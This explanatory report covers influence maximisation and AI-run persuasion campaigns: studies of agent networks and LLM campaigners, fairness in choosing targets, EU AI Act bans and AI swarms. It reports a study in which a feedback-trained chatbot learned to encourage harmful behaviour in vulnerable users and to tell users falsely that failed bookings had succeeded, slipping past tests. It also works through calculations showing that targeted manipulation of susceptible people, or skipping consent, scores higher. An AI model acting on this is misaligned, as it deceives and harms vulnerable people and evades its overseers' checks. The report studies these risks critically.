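Many Moltbook accounts disappear quickly. In the first 12 days, the median account was active for about two and a half minutes, and 46% of accounts posted or commented only once. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until the end of July and found that tens of thousands of accounts lasted less than two weeks, but only hundreds lasted three months or more. A planner's map of the network could therefore go out of date within days. The paper also found more one-way commenting than on Reddit in 2008, when Reddit was at a similar stage.

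Someone else may already control some of the hubs. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found at least one sign of coordinated puppet accounts, such as duplicate posts or synchronised posting, for 66% of agents. Activity remained concentrated on a few accounts throughout the eight weeks they studied, and it was still concentrated when they removed the suspicious accounts.

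Lu and colleagues also use a formula to predict that Moltbook's critical mass is above 30%. They argue that Moltbook is far from tipping because only 6.5% of posts get a reply, but a share of posts isn't comparable with a share of committed agents. In their formula, Moltbook's lack of real group discussion makes it harder for new norms to spread. In their own simulations with simple scripted agents, however, a new norm spread from 5% of agents when they met in pairs, but needed about 10% when they met in threes and 15% in fives. Nobody has measured the critical mass on the real site.

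### Separating a campaign's effect from drift

A group's opinions can change even if nobody campaigns, which is called baseline drift. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, measured it in a group of 30 agents. In every round, each agent read the posts of four others and rewrote its own opinion. The agents used the same model but had different personas and starting opinions. One campaigner argued for a claim and a rival argued against it. Another model read the posts afterwards and scored each opinion from −1 (complete rejection) to +1 (complete acceptance).

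Each run with a campaign had a matching run without one, with the same network, personas and starting opinions. The difference between the two is the campaign's effect. Across eight claims, opinions drifted without a campaign by amounts ranging from −0.15 for the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism to +0.15 for the true claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. When both sides campaigned on the MMR claim, drift accounted for about two-fifths of the total change in opinion. A planner who only compared opinions before and after would have credited the whole change to the campaigns.

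The campaigners, which were also language models, sometimes argued against their instructions. On the MMR claim, the campaigner told to support it called it false in 97% of its messages. On child mortality, the opponent supported the claim in 58% of its messages, and average opinion ended 0.21 higher than with no campaign. A planner who hadn't read the messages might conclude that the opponent's arguments had backfired, when most of them supported the claim.

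Matched runs are easy in a simulation but impossible on a live network, which can't be run twice. A planner on a live network could instead leave some groups of agents alone and compare them with the groups it contacts, provided the two sets rarely talk to each other.

### When to spend a budget against a rival

Nasim and Fay then tested the effect of timing, using the claim that economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. They chose it because opinion on it drifted least, and both campaigners mostly followed their instructions. Each side could send 250 messages, each to one agent, over 25 rounds. An early campaign used rounds 1–9, a late one used rounds 17–25, and a sustained one used all 25. Eight quiet rounds followed before the final measurement.

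The table shows how much higher the average opinion was at the end than in the matching runs with no campaign. The supporter tries to raise this number and the opponent tries to lower it. The +0.09 is an estimate from an average that Nasim and Fay report.

| | Opponent early | Opponent late |
|---|---|---|
| **Supporter early** | +0.06 | +0.15 |
| **Supporter late** | About +0.09 | +0.03 |

No pair of schedules is stable, because one side can always do better by switching:

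1. If both campaign early, the supporter gains by moving to late (from +0.06 to +0.09).
2. The opponent then gains by moving to late as well (from +0.09 to +0.03).
3. The supporter now gains by moving to early (from +0.03 to +0.15).
4. The opponent follows (from +0.15 to +0.06), and both are back where they started.

Adding the sustained schedule doesn't create a stable pair of schedules, because it was never either side's best reply. The supporter does best by avoiding the opponent's timing, while the opponent does best by matching the supporter's.

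A planner in this position should be unpredictable. Based on only the four numbers in the table, a supporter who campaigns early with probability 40% and late with probability 60% gets about +0.08 on average, whether the opponent campaigns early or late. DOSIM used the same kind of mixed strategy to handle uncertainty about the strength of influence.

These numbers are too imprecise to base a strategy on. Most cells average only eight runs, with margins of error between 0.03 and 0.10. When Nasim and Fay resampled their data, 81% of the samples had no stable pair. But the same pattern appeared when they repeated the early and late schedules on the child-mortality claim and on a network split into two communities with different opinions.

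They also replayed the same messages in a numerical model, where each opinion is a number and each message pushes it up or down by a set amount. In this model, campaigning late was the best choice for both sides in every sample, because whoever speaks last has the advantage. A planner that relied on this model would always save its budget for the end, and a rival could exploit this among the language-model agents. Nasim and Fay think the difference arises because the agents reinterpret each message in light of what they have already read and written. The experiment shows that the two populations respond differently but doesn't isolate the reason.

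Most of the effects also lasted through the quiet rounds, with exceptions such as small gains for the false claims about 5G and genetically modified food. Reaching agents early is less wasteful if the effect lasts. In people, the effect of AI conversations mostly fades within months, and eight rounds may be too short to show whether the agents' opinions would fade too. Ilami and Heydari also compared releasing information early and late, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

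### Choosing targets as the campaign unfolds

Nasim and Fay fixed the schedules in advance and chose recipients at random. An early or late campaign also reached about 28 of the 30 agents in each of its rounds, so there was almost no choice of whom to reach. The timing results therefore provide very little evidence about targeting.

Another part of their study suggests that targeting could help. When they sorted agents into two communities by opinion, the opponent's effect in a campaign without a rival fell from 0.087 to 0.032. Many of its messages went to agents who already rejected the claim and whose opinions could not shift much further. A planner who read the posts first could have sent those messages to the other community.

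None of these experiments tests an adaptive choice of targets, so they leave open whether choosing in stages has an advantage in these populations. Passaro and colleagues placed their committed agents before the start and left them there. Nasim and Fay's campaigners could adapt their wording after reading a sample of five posts each round, but could not choose who received it.

The test would need only small changes to Nasim and Fay's simulation. Three campaigners could each send perhaps five messages per round, one to random agents, another to the agents with the most readers, and the third to the agents whose latest posts seemed most open to persuasion. The third would have far more information than HEALER did, because every agent publishes its opinion in every round.

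## What does counting influenced people leave out?

Almost all the planners described so far maximise the number of people they influence. Two campaigns that each influence 100 people get the same score, even if one reaches every part of a community and the other only its best-connected part. The score also doesn't depend on whether the message is true or whether anyone agreed to take part.

### Who gets the message

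Suppose a planner can choose two seeds from 15 people in three separate clusters. Group 1 has a cluster of six and a cluster of five, and group 2 has a cluster of four. Each seed reaches everyone in its cluster and nobody else.

| Clusters seeded | People reached | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six and five | 11 | 100% | 0% |
| Six and four | 10 | 55% | 100% |
| Five and four | 9 | 45% | 100% |

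An ordinary planner picks the first row, and nobody in group 2 hears the message. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (Tsang, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) proposed two ways to prevent this.

Maximin fairness makes the share reached in the worst-off group as large as possible. It therefore favours the second row, where 55% of that group is reached. The total falls by one person, and four people who otherwise wouldn't hear the message now do.

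Greedy selection can't find this plan reliably, because the maximin score doesn't have diminishing returns. Any first seed adds zero, because one group still has nobody influenced. Once the cluster of six has a seed, a seed in group 2 raises the score from zero to 55%. Tsang and colleagues therefore give each group its own target and search for the highest share that all the groups can reach. If there are many more seeds than groups, their method comes close to guaranteeing each group 63% of that target.

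Maximin fairness can use many seeds on a group whose members hardly know one another. The other proposal, diversity constraints, requires only that each group do at least as well as it could alone with a share of the seeds proportional to its size. With small budgets, the result depends on rounding. Group 1's share of the two seeds is 1.47 and group 2's is 0.53. Tsang and colleagues round up, so the groups are due three seeds in total and no plan with two can satisfy both. *Fair Influence Maximization* (Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues, 2020) rounds down when describing the same rule, so group 2 is due nothing and the plan that leaves it out satisfies the constraints.

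Rahmattalabi and colleagues prefer to build fairness into the score itself. Their planner maximises a welfare function,

W = Σ N_c × u_c^α / α,

where N_c is the size of group c, u_c is the share of it that the message reaches, and α (below 1) sets how much the planner cares about inequality. If α were 1, W would simply be the number of people reached. A lower α makes the first few people reached in a group count for more than the last few. With α = 0.5, the plan that reaches 11 people scores 22 and the plan that reaches 10 scores about 24.2, so the planner includes group 2. The switch happens at an α of about 0.75.

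For α between 0 and 1, this score has diminishing returns, so greedy selection guarantees at least 63% of the best possible welfare. When α is zero (where the formula uses logarithms) or negative, any plan that influences nobody in one of the groups scores minus infinity.

### What fairness costs

Tsang and colleagues tested their methods in simulations on four networks of 60 to 70 homeless youths, with 15 seeds and p = 0.1. When they grouped the youths by sexual orientation, ordinary greedy selection reached almost nobody in the worst-off group. Their method for diversity constraints cut violations of those constraints by 55–65% compared with greedy selection. Enforcing either kind of fairness reduced the total number of youths reached by only about 5–13%.

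The loss can be much larger. On simulated networks for an obesity programme in California, maximin fairness between regions reduced the total by more than 28%. In theory, the reduction can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Suppose a planner has one seed, and a minority group has a single member, whose only friend belongs to the majority. Elsewhere in the network, one person in the majority has 1,000 friends. With p = 10%, seeding the popular person reaches 101 people on average. Maximin fairness requires some chance of reaching both groups, so the planner has to seed the friend instead, which reaches 1.1 people on average.

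A planner can use α to choose how much total reach to give up for fairness. Rahmattalabi and colleagues simulated a campaign about landslide safety in Sitka, Alaska, with 5,940 people in 16 communities defined by age, politics and whether they live there all year. They estimated the pattern of ties from interviews. At one end of the range, the share of people reached differed by 26 percentage points between the best-reached and worst-reached communities, and fairness reduced total reach by 5%. At the other end, the gap was 4 points and the reduction was 36%.

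When groups are connected, a planner who cares more about equality can end up with a wider gap between them, because a seed in a neglected group may pass the message to people in a group that was already doing well. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that every welfare function that meets their five other principles allows this on some network.

Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Rui, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* that welfare methods had been practical only for networks of a few hundred people. To speed these methods up, they adapt the fast backward sampling used in ordinary influence maximisation. *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) picks seeds for each group separately, which restores diminishing returns within the group. It then coordinates the choices to help the worst-off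 group.

The harder requirement is knowing who belongs to which group. A shelter may have to record people's sexual orientation to make sure that it isn't neglecting anyone on that basis. A July 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act allows organisations to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and when other data, including anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

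Fairness rules also share out a campaign's content among groups whether it helps or harms them. That is an improvement when the content is HIV advice, but if it were a scam, maximin fairness would only make sure that it reached every group.

### Who is easiest to persuade

A planner that counts conversions will favour people who are easy to convert, and some of them are easy to convert because they are vulnerable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which examines what a chatbot learns when its training rewards it for pleasing users.

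They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate the replies. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones. The experiments used about 128,000 opening situations of 28 kinds, covering therapy, ticket booking, personal advice and politics.

In the therapy conversations, simulated users described problems such as drinking, gambling or violent urges. Most rated sound advice highly, but a minority gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information often hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on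 the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot scored the same on them as it had before training. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but it backfired in the booking task, where the chatbot had learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking.

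Williams and colleagues found similar harmful behaviour in larger models, up to Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2024. The users were simulated, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them. It does show that if such people exist, a chatbot can learn to find them through ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

A planner that chooses whom to contact has the same incentive as the chatbot, which didn't choose whom to talk to. Suppose an AI system can contact 1,000 people, of whom 20 are especially susceptible. An honest message persuades 10% of the people in either group. A manipulative message persuades 60% of the susceptible people but 2% of the rest, most of whom see through it.

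| Plan | People persuaded, on average |
|---|---|
| Honest message to everyone | 100 |
| Manipulative message to everyone | 31.6 |
| Manipulative message to the 20, honest message to the rest | 110 |

If the system has to treat everyone alike, honesty works much better than manipulation. If it can tell the 20 apart, it does best by manipulating only them. An auditor who looked only at the overall success rate would see it rise from 10% to 11%. If the system could contact only 20 people, it would choose these 20.

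Personalisation had a small average benefit in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 0.43 points, but this doesn't rule out selective manipulation. A gain of 20 points among 2% of people, with no change among the rest, would raise the average by about as much. Researchers who want to detect such manipulation need to look at the most affected people separately.

### Whether people agreed, and whether the message is true

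The model does not distinguish between seeds who volunteered and seeds who don't know they were chosen. The peer leaders in the Los Angeles trials were volunteers who knew what they were going to tell their friends. When an AI system picks people on a social platform, they may not know that they were picked, or why.

The CAIMS planner allows for refusals, but a refusal lowers its reward only by leaving a training place empty. A planner that could avoid refusals by not asking permission would score higher. If an AI system persuades 10% of the people it talks to, it would persuade 100 of 1,000 people without asking permission, but only 50 if it asked first and half of them agreed to talk.

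Openness is sometimes more effective than stealth. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation converted more people, so a planner that counts conversions would have chosen it, but only for that reason.

Whether a message is true affects the calculation only through the propagation probability p. A true message and a false one with the same p on every tie have the same spread and the same best seeds. If people share the false one more because it is more exciting, it gets the higher score. Schroeder and colleagues argue that online platforms often reward content that provokes outrage and fear, which would tend to favour this kind of message.

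### What European law prohibits

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, restricts some of these practices. Two of the outright bans in Article 5 concern persuasion. Point (a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

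The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that it is enough for the system to cause the distortion, even if nobody intended it. It adds that providers may have a defence if the result was incidental and they had taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that accidentally learned to encourage vulnerable users to take drugs, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, could therefore fall under point (a).

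Much of influence maximisation remains legal. Under *Recital 29*, part of the act's explanatory text, ordinary lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation, so a company can choose well-connected customers for a truthful advert. Choosing people because they are lonely wouldn't breach point (b), since loneliness isn't on its list, but point (a) could apply if the system manipulated them. Political campaigns may often fall outside both bans. The Future of Privacy Forum gives political targeting as an example of a practice that can affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the act's sense.

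The European Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, according to its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. It also recommends reading the bans narrowly, because breaches carry the act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

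Both bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities have had the power to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The July 2026 amendment left both bans unchanged. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), it added two more, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

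Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless that is obvious, and requires those who publish deepfakes to label them. These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. But people can know they are talking to an AI system without knowing why it chose them.

### When the other voices are fake

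Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 about the dangers of one operator controlling many accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easier to detect.

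A swarm can create what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, the false impression that many unconnected people agree. Suppose someone has no idea whether a claim is true, and each person they hear from is right 60% of the time. If ten people independently say the claim is true, the chance that it is true rises to 98%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as at most one opinion, so the chance is at most 60%, but the person hearing from them can't tell which case they are in.

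The same trick might work on people who need reinforcement, because an operator can supply all the contacts required. The model would count each of these people as influenced, just as if real friends had persuaded them.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and past evidence gives some reason for caution. In Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the campaign's reliance on human staff limited its speed and ability to experiment, and that AI could remove those limits.

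For defence, they recommend looking for signs of coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. This means nobody has to decide what is true, but operators can train their agents to imitate a genuine grassroots movement. Stronger proof of identity would make fake accounts more expensive, though real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity.

### Writing the missing values into the objective

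The same planning methods can help a shelter spread HIV advice or a town prepare for landslides, and a planner can write some of the missing values into the problem. One version is to maximise the welfare function W subject to two rules:

- Every seed must come from A, the set of people who have agreed to take part.
- Every message must come from a list that someone independent has checked for accuracy.

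Greedy selection still works under the first rule. For α between 0 and 1, the planner gets at least 63% of the best welfare available with seeds from A. In the example with 15 people, if nobody in the cluster of six agrees, the planner seeds the clusters of five and four and reaches nine people, one fewer than under the fair plan.

Harm is harder to account for. A message about fasting might help most people but harm those with eating disorders. If the planner subtracts the number of people harmed from the score, adding a seed can lower the score, so the 63% guarantee no longer applies. Keeping vulnerable people off the list of seeds doesn't fully protect them, because their friends may pass the message on to them.

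A penalty for manipulation works only as well as the method for detecting it. In the example with 20 susceptible people, manipulation persuades 12 of them and honesty persuades two. Suppose the planner loses λ points for each of the 12 whom a checker identifies as manipulated. If the checker catches half of them, manipulation is worth 12 − 6λ, so honesty is the better choice when λ is above 1.67. If the system finds a subtler approach that the checker catches only 5% of the time, λ has to exceed 16.7. If the checker never catches the manipulation, raising the penalty doesn't help. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant moved towards subtler manipulation when it replaced lies with discouragement.

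Other omissions are hard to express as constraints. A seed's consent doesn't cover the friends who hear the message, and the planner can't ask those friends first without contacting them. A rule about groups protects only the groups someone thought to list. A limit on the number of accounts might reduce synthetic consensus, but it wouldn't measure how much a community loses when its members stop forming opinions independently.

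Someone also has to choose the objective and the constraints. Schroeder and colleagues consider countering swarms with AI agents that openly label their messages, but call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure because a government could use the agents to suppress dissent or help incumbents. They would allow it only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and verification that manipulation is taking place. They also warn that even accurate messages could do damage if there were so many that they drowned out the people they were meant to protect.
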